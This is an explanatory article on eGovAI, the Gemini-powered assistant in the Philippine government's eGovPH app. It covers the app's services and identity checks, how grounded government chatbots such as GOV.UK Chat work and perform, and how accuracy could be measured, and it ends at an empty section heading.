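# eGovAI, the Gemini-powered assistant in the Philippine government's eGovPH app

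## The eGovPH app and how AI assistants work

eGovPH is the Philippine government's mobile app for public services. It gathers services of national agencies and local governments in one place, so that a person with one account can show a digital identity card, fill in a travel declaration, pay a fee or apply for a local permit. The Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the ministry responsible for the government's digital systems, develops and runs it. The app also contains eGovAI, a set of AI tools to which DICT added features in September 2026 that run on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. How useful such an assistant can be depends a good deal on the app around it, and the app finishes fewer transactions by itself than its long list of services suggests.

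### Why the government built it

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and Ivan John Uy, then the DICT secretary, launched eGovPH at the presidential palace on 2 June 2023. Marcos said at the launch that the country had "fallen behind" in digitalisation, according to Manahan's (2023) report for ABS-CBN News. The first version offered SIM card registration, job applications, tourism and health information and some local government services. Many agencies were not yet included, and Uy told reporters that those with fairly advanced systems of their own had joined first while DICT was still working on the rest.

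The main complaint behind the project was queues. In *Speech During the Launching of the Bagong Pilipinas eGovPH Serbisyo Hub*, Marcos (2025) described how people usually wait two hours at one office for a signature and two more at the next, then learn that a clearance is missing and they must make another trip the following day. They have to take time off work and have someone else mind the children. A few weeks later, Marcos said an ordinary document took three days to get, Reganit (2025) reported for the Philippine News Agency. Long queues also attract "fixers", who take money to push someone's papers through. Marcos instructed that the app should involve no corruption, fixers or lines.

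At first, agencies had to be persuaded to join eGovPH. The E-Governance Act, which Marcos signed in September 2025, now requires them to offer their services online and connect them through the app, according to the *eGovPH App Guide (2026)* from FilipiKnow, a private website.

### The National ID as the way in

Anyone aged 18 or over can install the app and register with a mobile number and a one-time PIN. An unverified account can open only the news section, according to eGovPH's official help page, *Frequently Ask Question*, although FilipiKnow's guide lists the tourism tab instead. To use more of the app, the user has to link the account to the National ID, the identity system that the Philippine Statistics Authority runs under the name PhilSys.

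The user types in personal details and the number on their National ID, and the details must match the PhilSys record exactly, including the middle name. The user then takes a live selfie for a "liveness" check and may have to blink or turn their head, so a stolen photograph is not enough. One ID can verify only one mobile number. The ID ties the account to a particular person, while day-to-day logins use a phone number and a six-digit PIN.

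Users may once have had another way to get access. In *How to use the eGov app for easy Pinoy government services* (2024), David Almirol Jr., the DICT undersecretary who heads the e-government work, said that people without a National ID could upload a different government ID and that foreigners could scan their passports. But according to the help page and FilipiKnow's 2026 guide, full access requires the PhilSys number.

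Most adults can easily meet this requirement. Marcos put the number of digital National IDs at 88 million in July 2025, and DICT put it at more than 92 million a year later. The digital card is as valid as the plastic one, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *Digital National ID Now Available via eGovPH App* (2025). Private companies rely on the system too. Liang's *24.4M Filipinos use national ID to open GCash accounts* (2026) reports that 24.4 million people, 61 percent of the users the mobile wallet GCash had signed up, opened their accounts with a National ID in card, paper or digital form. Acceptance in person is less consistent. In a June 2026 column for the Daily Tribune, Carl Magadia complained that banks and even government offices still insist on photocopies and laminated cards, although the central bank has told banks to accept the digital version.

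### What the app completes and what it passes on

DICT says on the help page that eGovPH supplements the agencies' online systems and does not replace them. Users can complete some services entirely in the app, while for others the app mostly directs them elsewhere. The table draws mainly on FilipiKnow's guide.

| Service | In the app | Outside the app |
|---|---|---|
| Digital IDs | Full display, even offline after the first loading | Acceptance by the bank or office |
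| eTravel, the declaration for people entering or leaving the country | The whole form and an immediate QR code | A scan at the airport |
| eGovPay | Choice of fee and payment method | The payment itself, through a bank or mobile wallet |
| eReport, for crimes, fires, scams and accidents | The report, with photos and a reference number | The response by police, fire bureau or another agency |
| Clearance from the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) | Application and appointment, or sometimes only a link | Processing by the NBI |
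| Birth, marriage and death certificates | Usually a link to the statistics authority's request channels | Processing and delivery |

The NBI clearance, a background check that employers often want, shows how easy it is to oversell this. Almirol said at a technology summit that people can apply for one in about five minutes, according to BitPinas' *DICT Usec*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site. That time covers only the application, which the bureau then processes at its own pace. FilipiKnow tells readers whose clearance is late to contact the bureau.

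The local services available through eGovPH depend on the town. The regional office of the interior department (DILG) lists business permit applications and local tax payments among the transactions that the app is meant to automate, and NoypiGeeks, a technology site, adds sanitary and construction permits. But only some local governments have begun to integrate their services, as Lamiel (2026) pointed out in *eGov app: a digital government, halfway there*. The permit feature does not help residents of towns that have not joined.

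DICT's latest count, from July 2026, is 1,332 e-services in 95 modules. Manila Bulletin's *DICT's eGovPH super app serves over 13 million users since 2023* (2025) gives a June 2025 total of 1,380, made up of 75 national services and 1,305 local government websites and services. GMA News' *How Marcos' digital plans have fared, a year after SONA 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about 40. These counts cannot all be of the same thing, so they don't show whether the number of services has grown. Links to town hall websites are probably included in one count but not another.

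### How the app reaches records it does not hold

"Each government agency will still maintain its respective systems and databases," Almirol told reporters in May 2025, according to Ogerio (2025) in BusinessMirror. The statistics authority keeps National ID data, and the housing fund keeps its own data. DICT did not build one large database of citizens and, by this account, stores no personal data.

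Two technologies make up for the lack of a central file. One is single sign-on, which lets a person log in once and use many systems. Almirol explained it in Manila Bulletin's *eGovPH Super App is your single gateway to government services* (2023) with the example of PhilHealth, the national health insurer. Members could already check their contributions on PhilHealth's website with a separate login. In eGovPH, they tap the health button and see the same figures. The sign-on uses OAuth 2.0, according to Newsbytes.PH's *eGovPH hackathon showcases APIs but draws complaints over execution* (2026). OAuth is a common standard under which one system gives another a temporary token in place of the user's password. In this kind of lookup, the app typically presents the token, and the insurer's system checks it, finds the member in its own database and sends the contributions back to the app.

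The other is the eGov Data Exchange, or eGovDX, which carries messages between agencies. To check an applicant's details, one agency's system can query the agency that holds the record and get a confirmation without receiving the whole file. BitPinas describes it similarly. DICT reports more than 950 million transactions over the exchange by June 2026.

Almirol's claim that DICT stores nothing is somewhat doubtful. The eGovPH help page says that with single sign-on, the system will save what users have entered and supply it again in later transactions, so the data must be stored somewhere. More importantly for an AI assistant, there is no single citizen file to open, so any personal record it uses has to come from an agency whose system is connected, running and up to date.

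### Downloads are not users

The most recent dated figure for the app is 61 million downloads, from 22 July 2026. That figure and the count of more than 900 million transactions are DICT's own, since both come from *DICT Usec. for eGovernment Dave Almirol at the eGovPH Hackaton* (2026), an article the department sponsored in the Inquirer. A month earlier, DICT had announced 56 million downloads and an average of 100,000 a day, according to GMA News' *eGovPH usage up 700%, transactions surpass 800 million*. The totals imply a faster rate of about 175,000 a day, as they rose from 40 million in late March to 61 million in late July. The rush caused an outage in April.

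The government has raised its targets as it passed them. The first was 30 million by 2028. By March 2026 DICT was aiming for 40 million that year and 60 million by 2028, and it reached 40 million within weeks. Downloads have now reached the 2028 target two years early, but Manila Bulletin's *DICT aims to reach 60 million eGovPH users by 2028* (2026) reported that target as 60 million *users*, and used "40 million downloads" and "40 million users" for the same milestone.

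Downloads, registered users, verified users and active users are different counts. A download is one installation, and someone who replaces a phone may add a second. A registered user has an account, and one person can have several accounts under different mobile numbers, according to the help page. A verified user has linked an account to a National ID, so this count is the closest of these to a count of people. An active user has opened the app recently. DICT's announcements of June and July 2026 include downloads and transactions, but not the number of verified accounts or monthly active users. The older figures don't help much either, because in June 2025 DICT claimed over 13 million users while the app's website showed a little more than five million downloads.

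DICT has also said that the app covers about 75 percent of Filipino adults, which implies about 81 million adults if each of the 61 million downloads is by a different adult. According to BitPinas's report of the same talk, 92 million digital IDs represented about 95 percent of adults, which implies about 97 million adults. At least one of these percentages is wrong.

That is very unlikely. *PSA: Internet use reaches 57.9 million Filipinos in 2024* (Lopez, 2026) reports a Philippine Statistics Authority finding that 57.9 million people aged 15 to 64 used the internet between July and September 2024. So eGovPH has more downloads than the country had internet users in that age group two years earlier. People over 64, Filipinos abroad and new internet users will account for some of the gap, but it is hardly plausible that every internet user has the app.

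### People without a phone or a connection

The same survey gives the best available measure of who is left out. Internet users made up 78.2 percent of the age group, and the other 21.8 percent, or 16.2 million people, had not been online in those three months. Because the app also requires a smartphone, 78 percent is best treated as a ceiling on the share who could have used eGovPH at the time. The survey also stops at age 64, around when many people start to need pensions and senior citizen cards.

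Marcos has been more optimistic. He said that the country had 89 million Facebook users and that anyone who could use Facebook should be able to use eGovPH. The 89 million figure probably counts accounts rather than people, since there are only 57.9 million internet users. Marcos promised training for farmers and older people who are not online, and suggested that their children could help.

Smaller hurdles include the iPhone version's 251-megabyte download, a real cost on prepaid data, and its language, since English is the only one in its App Store listing, DICT's *eGovPH*. The app also has no browser version. That may partly change, since DICT's eGov team is building a national web portal, Gov.PH, with Filipino open-source developers (Nazareno, 2026, *Philippines to adopt BetterGov.PH as official gov't portal*). The government has also raised the number of free Wi-Fi sites from 4,000 in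 2022 to almost 19,000 in 2025.

The most direct answer to the problem is in-person service centres where people can deal with several agencies in one visit. Marcos opened the first Bagong Pilipinas eGovPH Serbisyo Hub in San Juan City, Metro Manila, on 18 July 2025. Another opened in Mandaue City, Cebu, in March 2026, with desks for social security, civil records, labour, health and welfare. A section of the app has the same name as these centres.

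### Answering and acting

A **large language model** is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text, speech or images. It builds a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. As a result, it can write fluently on nearly any subject, but it can also state a wrong fee as fluently as the right one.

**Gemini** is Google's family of such models. It is also the name of Google's consumer assistant, which the company says had more than 900 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026 (Teh, 2026, *Google: Gemini users in SE Asia more than double in a year*). Other organisations can build the models into their own software, as DICT has done.

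**Grounding** means making a model answer from retrieved official documents instead of from its training alone. The software searches a collection of documents, such as agency web pages, then gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The reply can then be as current as the documents, but their quality limits how good it can be.

A **tool call** is a structured request that a model generates for another program to do something, such as look up a record or submit a form. The other program then carries out the request or rejects it.

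An **AI agent** is a language model connected to other software in this way, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Philippine government also plans to use agents outside eGovPH. Computer Weekly's *Philippine government taps Google Cloud to deploy AI agents* (2026) describes a programme that includes Gemini tools for civil servants.

Suppose the owner of a food stall asks, "What do I need to renew my permit?" An ungrounded model may produce a plausible list of requirements from another city or from two years ago. A grounded model finds the city's current page and takes the documents and fee from there. Neither answer renews the permit. If the list is wrong, the owner finds out at the counter and loses a morning.

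If the owner then types, "Renew it for me," an agent would send one tool call to fetch last year's permit, fill in the form from that record, show it to the owner for approval, and send further calls to submit it and start the payment. If the old record has the wrong address and nobody notices, the city receives a false application that the owner has paid for. If the city never connected its permit system to the app, no program can receive the call, and the agent can only explain the procedure and offer a link, as a search engine would.

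## From the first eGovAI tools to the Gemini launch

The first eGovAI was a menu of separate AI tools inside eGovPH, several of which had little to do with government. It could explain a procedure and point people to the right office, but DICT did not say it could apply for anything on their behalf. In September 2026, DICT launched new Gemini-powered features meant to automate transactions. Details of that launch are scarce, and some of what DICT launched was already in the app.

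### When the first tools appeared

DICT's eGovAI web page has a 2024 copyright notice. By 22 December of that year, Mobile ID World's *Philippines DICT Expands eGovPH App with AI Features and Digital Travel Services* had reported that the department was adding AI to the app.

Other accounts suggest that eGovAI is newer. YugaTech's undated article *The eGovPH AI could start an automated future for the PH* says the chatbot was released the previous year. It also mentions a recent outage, and if that was the April 2026 outage, the chatbot was released in 2025. NoypiGeeks still called eGovAI new when the app had 36 million downloads, probably in early 2026. DICT may have announced the tools in late 2024, opened the chatbot to most users in 2025 and kept promoting it afterwards.

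### What was on the menu

The table lists the tools on DICT's page, with the department's descriptions shortened.

| Tool | Purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Assistant | Answers questions about government services at any hour and directs users to the right place |
| Translator | Translates in real time, with support for several Philippine languages |
| Laws and Regulation | Gives access to national and local laws and policies |
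| Document Extractor | Turns photos or scans of forms, receipts and IDs into text |
| Identity AI | Uses facial recognition to confirm that a live person is present |
| Résumé builder | Helps users prepare a résumé |
| Tourism | Suggests destinations and gives travel and cultural information |
| Speech Maker | Writes speeches for formal and public occasions |
| Coder/Programmer | Writes and corrects computer code |
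| Image Identifier | Identifies everyday objects |
| "Open AI" | Offers automation, data analysis and "intelligent decision-making in digital governance" |

Only the first five tools obviously help people get something done at an agency. The speech writer and the coder make more sense if DICT also wanted eGovAI to be a free general-purpose AI service, as a DICT official later presented it.

Some of the tools don't need a language model. The Document Extractor uses optical character recognition, which recognizes letters in a picture and converts them into text that a person can copy or edit. It saves typing, but a misread digit in an ID number is as easy to miss as a typing error.

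Identity AI does the same kind of liveness check that people complete when linking their account to the National ID. Identifying the person in front of the camera requires a separate comparison with a stored picture. According to BitPinas, DICT has also linked eGovAI to tools against deepfakes, which are AI-generated images or videos that imitate real people. The name eGovAI therefore covers security software as well as the assistant.

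The item called "Open AI" is the hardest to understand. The label suggests that the tool used a model from OpenAI (written as one word), the American company that makes ChatGPT, but the description doesn't mention the company or explain what a user could do with the tool. It refers to decision-making in digital governance, which sounds like a job for officials, yet the tool was on a public menu next to the travel guides. It is also the only tool whose description mentions automation.

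YugaTech lists a Trip Planner, which puts together an itinerary, and an AI Law Assistant, which gives people basic information before they consult a lawyer. These are probably the Tourism and Laws and Regulation tools under other names, or later versions of them. The difference between a library of laws and an assistant matters because someone who gets a wrong summary from an assistant may never look at the text, which a library would show them directly.

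### "A free alternative to ChatGPT"

In an interview in early 2026, DICT undersecretary Almirol promoted eGovAI as a free alternative to ChatGPT. NoypiGeeks had some reservations and wrote that he "bragged" about the feature.

eGovAI's price was not much of an advantage, since ChatGPT already had a free version. ChatGPT also became easier to reach in June 2026, when the messaging app Viber began offering it free to Philippine users within the app (Purnell, 2026, *Viber, OpenAI bring free ChatGPT to mobile Philippine app users*). By contrast, if eGovAI follows the rule for most of eGovPH, users have to link their National ID before they can ask it anything, even for a speech or a travel plan.

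A government assistant should have an advantage on questions about government, because DICT can give it official documents and connect it to agencies' systems. The first chatbot made poor use of this advantage, and users reported glitches and errors, including answers that ignored the Philippine context. YugaTech still called eGovAI "a first step forward", though it was more optimistic about what developers might do with the platform than about the existing chatbot.

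By August 2026, according to BitPinas's article on Almirol's talk at the ASEAN Tech Summit, organisations and local governments could also use eGovAI's infrastructure to build their own chatbots and specialised language models. A city could, in principle, offer a chatbot that deals only with its own permits and fees. BitPinas also lists eGovAI as one of six core components of the government's digital system. The others are the app, the data exchange, a government cloud, a blockchain network and E-Verify, the service that banks and mobile wallets use to check identities.

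The name "eGovAI" can therefore mean either the chatbot on someone's phone or the shared system on which a town hall might build another chatbot. If one city's chatbot worked well, it would not follow that the national assistant does too, and the number of chatbots doesn't measure how many people use any of them.

### The launch of 21 September 2026

Henry Aguda, then the DICT secretary, spoke at the launch of eGovAI on 21 September 2026. According to Ronda's Philippine Star report, *Government launches AI on eGovPH superapp* (2026), the new features are meant to automate government transactions at no cost to Filipinos and provide other services such as translation. Aguda said DICT's own developers had built the features and that they ran on Gemini.

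Gemini was already in the app before the launch. BitPinas had reported by 26 August that eGovAI included "models like Google Gemini", and the assistant had offered translation since its first version. The automation appears to be new, but "automate" could mean anything from copying a name and address from the National ID into a form to filling in the whole application, submitting it and arranging the payment.

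In June 2026 DICT and Google Cloud (2026) announced a multi-year partnership on AI and cybersecurity. GovInsider's *Philippines’ DICT to integrate AI agents in the government’s digital platforms* describes the aim of letting people speak or text in their local language to register a business, check a health centre's schedule or apply for disaster relief. Checking a schedule is by far the easiest of these, since the assistant only has to find and relay information. To register a business or apply for relief, it has to submit something in the user's name.

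The September features may be the first part of that plan, but it is not clear which transactions they cover, which of them worked on the first day, which languages the translator handles or which version of Gemini they use. Google's Gemini models differ in speed, price and ability, so the name alone is a poor guide to how good the answers will be.

"At no cost" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means that users do not pay for the AI. It probably does not mean that permits are free, since agencies still charge fees and the app has a feature for paying them.

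Aguda's remark about DICT's own developers matters because, although Google trains the model, the team that builds a service on it normally writes the model's instructions, chooses the documents it can search and connects it to other systems. If DICT's developers did this work, the department controls much of what determines whether eGovAI is useful.

There is some evidence that the connections were under way two months before the launch. In July 2026 DICT held a two-day hackathon and showed participants nine government APIs, according to Newsbytes.PH. An API is a defined way for one program to make requests of another, and an agent's tool calls depend on it. Participants complained about the event's registration problems, delays and judging.

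The table compares the first tools with the September features.

| | First eGovAI | September 2026 features |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced by December 2024 | Launched on 21 September 2026 |
| Developer | DICT | DICT |
| Model | Not disclosed on DICT's page; Gemini included by August 2026 | Gemini, version unclear |
| Transactions | Guidance and directions | Automation, extent unclear |
| Translation | "Multiple Philippine languages" | Included, languages unclear |
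| Price for the user | Free | Free |

### After the launch

Public figures on how many people use the new features are hard to find. DICT's download and transaction totals cover the whole app and date from two months before the launch. Judging the automation would require knowing how many people asked eGovAI to do something and how many of those requests led to a completed transaction.

Aguda left office four weeks after the launch. Robert Joseph M. de Claro took over as secretary on 19 October 2026 and promised lower internet prices, better telecommunications and faster licensing for internet providers, according to Newsbytes.PH's *New DICT chief vows to lower Internet costs, streamline licensing* (2026). These priorities may matter to eGovAI because people who cannot afford mobile data cannot use the assistant on their phones. De Claro also wanted DICT to be a "lighthouse" that guides agencies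 and state-owned companies in using technology for public services. That could help eGovAI if it connects more agencies' systems to the app.

De Claro also said the department needed organisational changes, which could affect the people who work on eGovAI. However, the new secretary may not change the project's direction. The app had already continued past the tenure of Ivan John Uy, the secretary who launched it in 2023, and Almirol was still the undersecretary in charge of e-government when Aguda left.

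Almirol's team had meanwhile taken on another large project. On 18 October, the day before the handover, Nazareno reported that the government was adopting BetterGov.PH, a volunteer-built website, as its official national portal. Jason Torres, a technology entrepreneur, had started BetterGov.PH the year before after seeing other countries' government websites. DICT's eGov team and its open-source partners presented the new Gov.PH at the BetterGov.PH Summit in Eastwood City, Metro Manila.

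If it is well maintained, the portal could give eGovAI official pages to search and base its answers on. It is unclear whether DICT plans to connect the two.

BetterGov is also recruiting people for this kind of work through a three-month fellowship, which pairs developers with public-sector leaders to build digital tools and improve the country's open data (Nazareno, 2026, *BetterGov seeks developers to build digital tools for gov’t*). Because anyone may reuse open data, good data on fees, offices and requirements would be useful to eGovAI and any competing assistant. Outsiders could also use it to check eGovAI's answers, which they cannot do by examining Gemini because Google does not publish the model.

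## How the assistant answers questions about public services

An assistant that answers questions about permits and benefits should take its answers from the offices that set the rules. DICT has not explained whether or how eGovAI does this. The fullest public account of such a system describes GOV.UK Chat, an assistant built by the United Kingdom's Government Digital Service, which runs the government website GOV.UK. Its design shows that many steps must work properly for a user to get a correct answer.

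TechPilipinas' *DICT, Google Cloud ink multi-year AI, cybersecurity deal* and Newsbytes.PH (2026) both list questions about disaster relief among the uses that DICT planned for its AI agents. For example, a homeowner who lost a roof in a typhoon might ask, "What papers do I need for disaster relief?"

### Preparing the documents

Most of the grounding work happens before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to the public record of the system by DSIT, the British technology ministry, the software first removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. It then splits these at their headings into about 700,000 shorter passages. Each passage keeps its headings, because a list of papers under "Requirements" is useless without the name of the programme above it.

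A separate, simpler AI model, called an embedding model, turns every passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search can match "my roof is gone" with a page about "damaged dwellings" even though they share no words. Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index.

But if the town changes its relief requirements and nobody edits the page, the assistant will repeat the old list and add an official link. GOV.UK Chat ranks newer and more authoritative kinds of document higher, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). That ranking helps with outdated information only when a newer page exists.

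*Hi, how may I assist you?* (Brumund, Singh and Werkmeister), a guide from the German development agency GIZ, warns against underestimating the work of preparing and maintaining a chatbot's content. In the Philippines, much of that work would fall to agencies and town halls because they publish the rules.

### From the question to the right passages

GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user why. Otherwise, a language model classifies the message. The system responds to greetings with a greeting, politely declines requests for personal advice and suggests what to do instead, and sends questions about government guidance to the search. It also uses earlier messages as context, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), so it can interpret a follow-up such as "and for renters?"

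If a question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask for more detail. The agency added this feature after its first pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question.

The homeowner's question needs that treatment because it doesn't mention a town. Ogerio reported that by May 2025 eGovPH included services from 75 national agencies and about 900 local government offices, and a city can run its own assistance programme with its own paperwork. Valenzuela City, in Metro Manila, has its own social welfare chatbot, DotBot, which four trained social workers manage, according to Manila Bulletin's *Valenzuela gov't launches DotBot*. Someone in the next city may need different documents from the ones Valenzuela requires.

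Searching by meaning makes this mistake more likely. Two cities' relief pages mean almost the same thing, so their numbers are close and the wrong city's page may come first. The software needs to filter by place separately. In principle eGovPH could take the town from the user's National ID record, but someone who has fled a typhoon may need help in another town.

GOV.UK Chat is a weak test of this problem because it searches one national website, and British local councils publish their rules on their own sites.

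The town may also have published nothing. A search by meaning ranks whatever is in the index, so it can still return the closest passages, perhaps a page about national aid and a neighbouring town's list. In such cases GOV.UK Chat is supposed to give a "partial" answer, which contains the available guidance and a note that the answer is incomplete.

### Writing and checking the answer

The software now sends the language model the question and the best passages, along with a description of each page. It instructs the model to answer only from these passages and to list the pages it used. According to DSIT's record, it also instructs the model to ignore its training data.

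That instruction usually works, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training. Suppose many Philippine offices ask for a certificate from the barangay, the smallest unit of local government. A model might add one to the list of required documents even though this town's page doesn't mention it. The extra item would look like the others and have the same link beneath it.

A link is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be. The homeowner can see which page the software used, but has to open it to check whether it supports the answer. Someone with a damaged house and little mobile data may well not do that.

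GOV.UK Chat has two filters, called guardrails. The first blocks inappropriate questions. The second sends the finished answer through a language model again to check its quality and tone, and to catch personal data or advice that the assistant should not give. The user sees the answer only if it passes. This is one reason the assistant can't display its answer word by word as the model writes it, as many chatbots do. The agency is considering word-by-word display because people want faster answers, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails.

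A human should take over when the assistant's documents don't cover the question or the case is unusual, for example because a flood destroyed the papers that the office requires. GOV.UK Chat could not hand users over to a person during its pilots. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, and the agency says it is working on a way to transfer them to departments' support staff.

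A good answer to the homeowner might therefore be short. It would list the documents needed for the national programme, link to the page, state that the town's own requirements are missing, and give the phone number of the local social welfare office.

### Why the first eGovAI chatbot gave American answers

The first eGovAI chatbot failed in more obvious ways. According to a YugaTech article, its developers overlooked simple restrictions that would have kept it to the Philippine context and to government services. The article also reproduces a headline from the business news site Bilyonaryo calling the chatbot "still in factory setting" because it answered local concerns with information about the United States.

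The American answers look like a failure of grounding. A model without official passages has to rely on its training, and English-language text contains a great deal about American agencies. Both countries have a social security system, for example. If someone asks in English how to correct their name with "social security" and the software supplies no Philippine page, the model is quite likely to answer about the American one. DICT has not explained what went wrong, so the chatbot may also have searched official documents but found the wrong ones or none.

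eGovAI is not limited to government topics, a failure of scope that a step for sorting incoming questions should prevent. This may have been partly deliberate, since DICT wanted eGovAI to compete with ChatGPT. A chatbot that discusses films is not dangerous in itself, but people may trust its answers more than they should because it has the government's name on it.

DICT could have removed most of the American answers with a one-line instruction telling the model that its users are in the Philippines, but that would not have made the remaining answers correct. Filipinos will usually notice when an answer refers to an American agency, but a plausible list of required documents from the wrong Philippine city is much harder to spot. So a drop in complaints about foreign answers would be poor evidence that the assistant had become accurate.

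### How well Gemini does without documents

A newer model will make fewer mistakes even without grounding. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer without it. They used an AI model to create 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK pages, with the questions written in the style of online forum posts. They then gave 11 language models a large sample of the questions to answer without searching.

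Another model split each answer into single claims and compared them with the reference answer. Precision, *P*, is the share of those claims that the reference answer supports. Recall, *R*, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

If the homeowner needs five documents and the model lists eight, four of them correct, then *P* is 0.5, *R* is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62. The model has found most of the required documents, but the homeowner would waste time on four unnecessary ones and still arrive at the office without one it requires.

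Gemini-3-Flash had a mean score of 0.815 and a median of 0.897. The mean is lower because some answers were very bad, and users cannot easily tell which ones. The model answered almost every question, whether or not it had the facts. It declined only 0.8 percent of them, and even that figure may be too high, since the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7 percent of ordinary answers.

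A true claim counts against a model if the reference answer doesn't include it, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. They may also overstate how well Gemini answers questions about Philippine services. GOV.UK is well organised and seems to be an important part of models' training text, while a small Philippine town's relief page probably is not. However, Google has since released newer models, and a good search would supply many of the missing facts.

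### GOV.UK Chat's results

GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented test of a grounded government assistant. The figures in the table come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), except those for the public release, which come from its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot | First weeks of public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Began in 2024 | Four weeks in 2025 | 26 March to mid-May 2026 |
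| Users | 10,136 | 641 | More than 7,800 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 | More than 15,000 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 questions within its scope | Number not given |

Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers marked inaccurate addressed only part of the question. The agency credits both its own data scientists and better language models for the improvement, so it's hard to tell how much came from better searching.

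The assistant answered 88 percent of in-scope questions. If the 90 percent accuracy rate applies only to questions it answered, then of 100 people who each ask an in-scope question, about 79 would get an accurate answer, nine would get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 would get none. The 12 are better off than the nine because they know they have to look elsewhere.

The guardrails blocked all 508 attempts that users made during the two pilots to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which users found acceptable, though they were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster ones.

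The evidence on what users thought is more limited. In the app study, the agency analysed only 45 survey responses. Of those respondents, 33 (73 percent) found the assistant useful and 29 (64 percent) were satisfied with it.

After the quiet release in March, the agency reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gave no new accuracy figures. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, so only about 1.4 percent of them had tried the assistant. This is unsurprising, since the agency had not yet advertised it. In its launch statement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the British government said the assistant could answer up to half of callers' questions. That is an estimate, and a fall in actual calls to telephone helplines would be better evidence.

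In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people in Britain who cannot afford tax advice, put common tax questions to the GOV.UK chatbot and got mixed results. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer on whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest has to file a tax return. When the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot answered that no capital gains tax would be due. But the tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a lot of tax.

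In another question, an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The assistant confidently answered no. That is right only if the pension is their whole income, because the £35,000 limit applies to total income. The answer went on to suggest checking this, but someone who read only the first sentence would have missed it.

The pension answer shows a limit of grounding: it doesn't supply facts about the user. The assistant linked to the correct rule on the website, but it should have asked the pensioner about other income before it said no. Relief for the homeowner could also depend on personal details, such as whether they own the house or have already had help from another programme.

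LITRG found an accuracy rate below 90 percent, though it noted that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The two results are compatible, because accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all topics, and tax rules have many exceptions.

In August 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service still called GOV.UK Chat experimental. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three screens shown to new users, one of which warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources. The *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make users responsible for checking the answers.

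### America.gov and the finance department's chatbot

The closest comparison by supplier is America.gov, which also has Google as its technology partner. The US government launched it on 29 September 2026, eight days after the new eGovAI. America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources and shows them with its answers (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). People can type or speak their questions, or upload a PDF from an agency and ask what it means.

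The US administration wants its chatbot site to become the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026). For now, the site only provides information. It can explain how to claim a pension, for example, but can't file the claim. Support for forms, applications and renewals is due in 2027, which gives the US government a year to find wrong answers before the assistant acts on them. This approach is more cautious than that of DICT, which launched automation while the quality of eGovAI's answers was still unknown, or Ukraine's Diia.AI, which can already deliver a service within the chat.

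America.gov doesn't require an account, so anyone can test it. Oberoi reports advice to double-check important information but no accuracy results.

The Philippine evidence is older and much smaller. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Department of Finance launched a chatbot called TESA to answer common questions about tax exemptions. For *Digital Transformation in Government*, a 2024 thesis at the University of the Philippines Open University, Cruz interviewed two experts and held focus groups with seven users from embassies and international organisations. The users liked instant replies at any hour, but they reported outdated information and poor answers to complex questions, and still preferred a person for special cases.

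Cruz worked in the revenue office that TESA was meant to relieve, and the proposal for it grew out of Cruz's training there. That makes the criticism more credible, although users may have been polite to Cruz because that office handles their applications. Nine people are enough to show that a problem exists, but too few to show how common it is. Still, outdated information was a problem even for a chatbot that covered one procedure at one department, and eGovAI has to cover hundreds of offices.

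### What DICT would need to measure

DICT does not appear to have published accuracy results for either version of eGovAI. Its eGovAI website doesn't list the documents the AI Assistant's answers are based on or describe any tests.

The most useful figure would be the share of real questions that eGovAI answers correctly and completely, as judged by staff at the responsible office. DICT would have to publish it separately for each major service and for a range of towns, because a good average could include excellent answers about passports and bad ones about relief. It would also need to test questions in Philippine languages, since translation errors can make a correct English answer wrong.

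A second measure is how often the assistant refuses or asks for more information when it should. Testers can measure this by including questions that have no published answer or that leave out the town. If the assistant answers them all, it is guessing. Testers should also check whether each linked page supports the claims above the link, and change a fee on a test page to see how long the assistant keeps giving the old fee.

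Majithia and colleagues have released software that generates test questions when given the address of a government website, and outsiders could use it on Philippine pages. But the software would copy any outdated rules on those pages into its reference answers, so an assistant could get a perfect score by repeating them. Staff at the relevant offices would have to correct the reference answers first.

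Such a test would not need to be large. With 400 questions, 20 from each of 20 towns, a measured accuracy of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more if the assistant was much less accurate for a few towns than for the rest.

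## How the assistant carries out transactions

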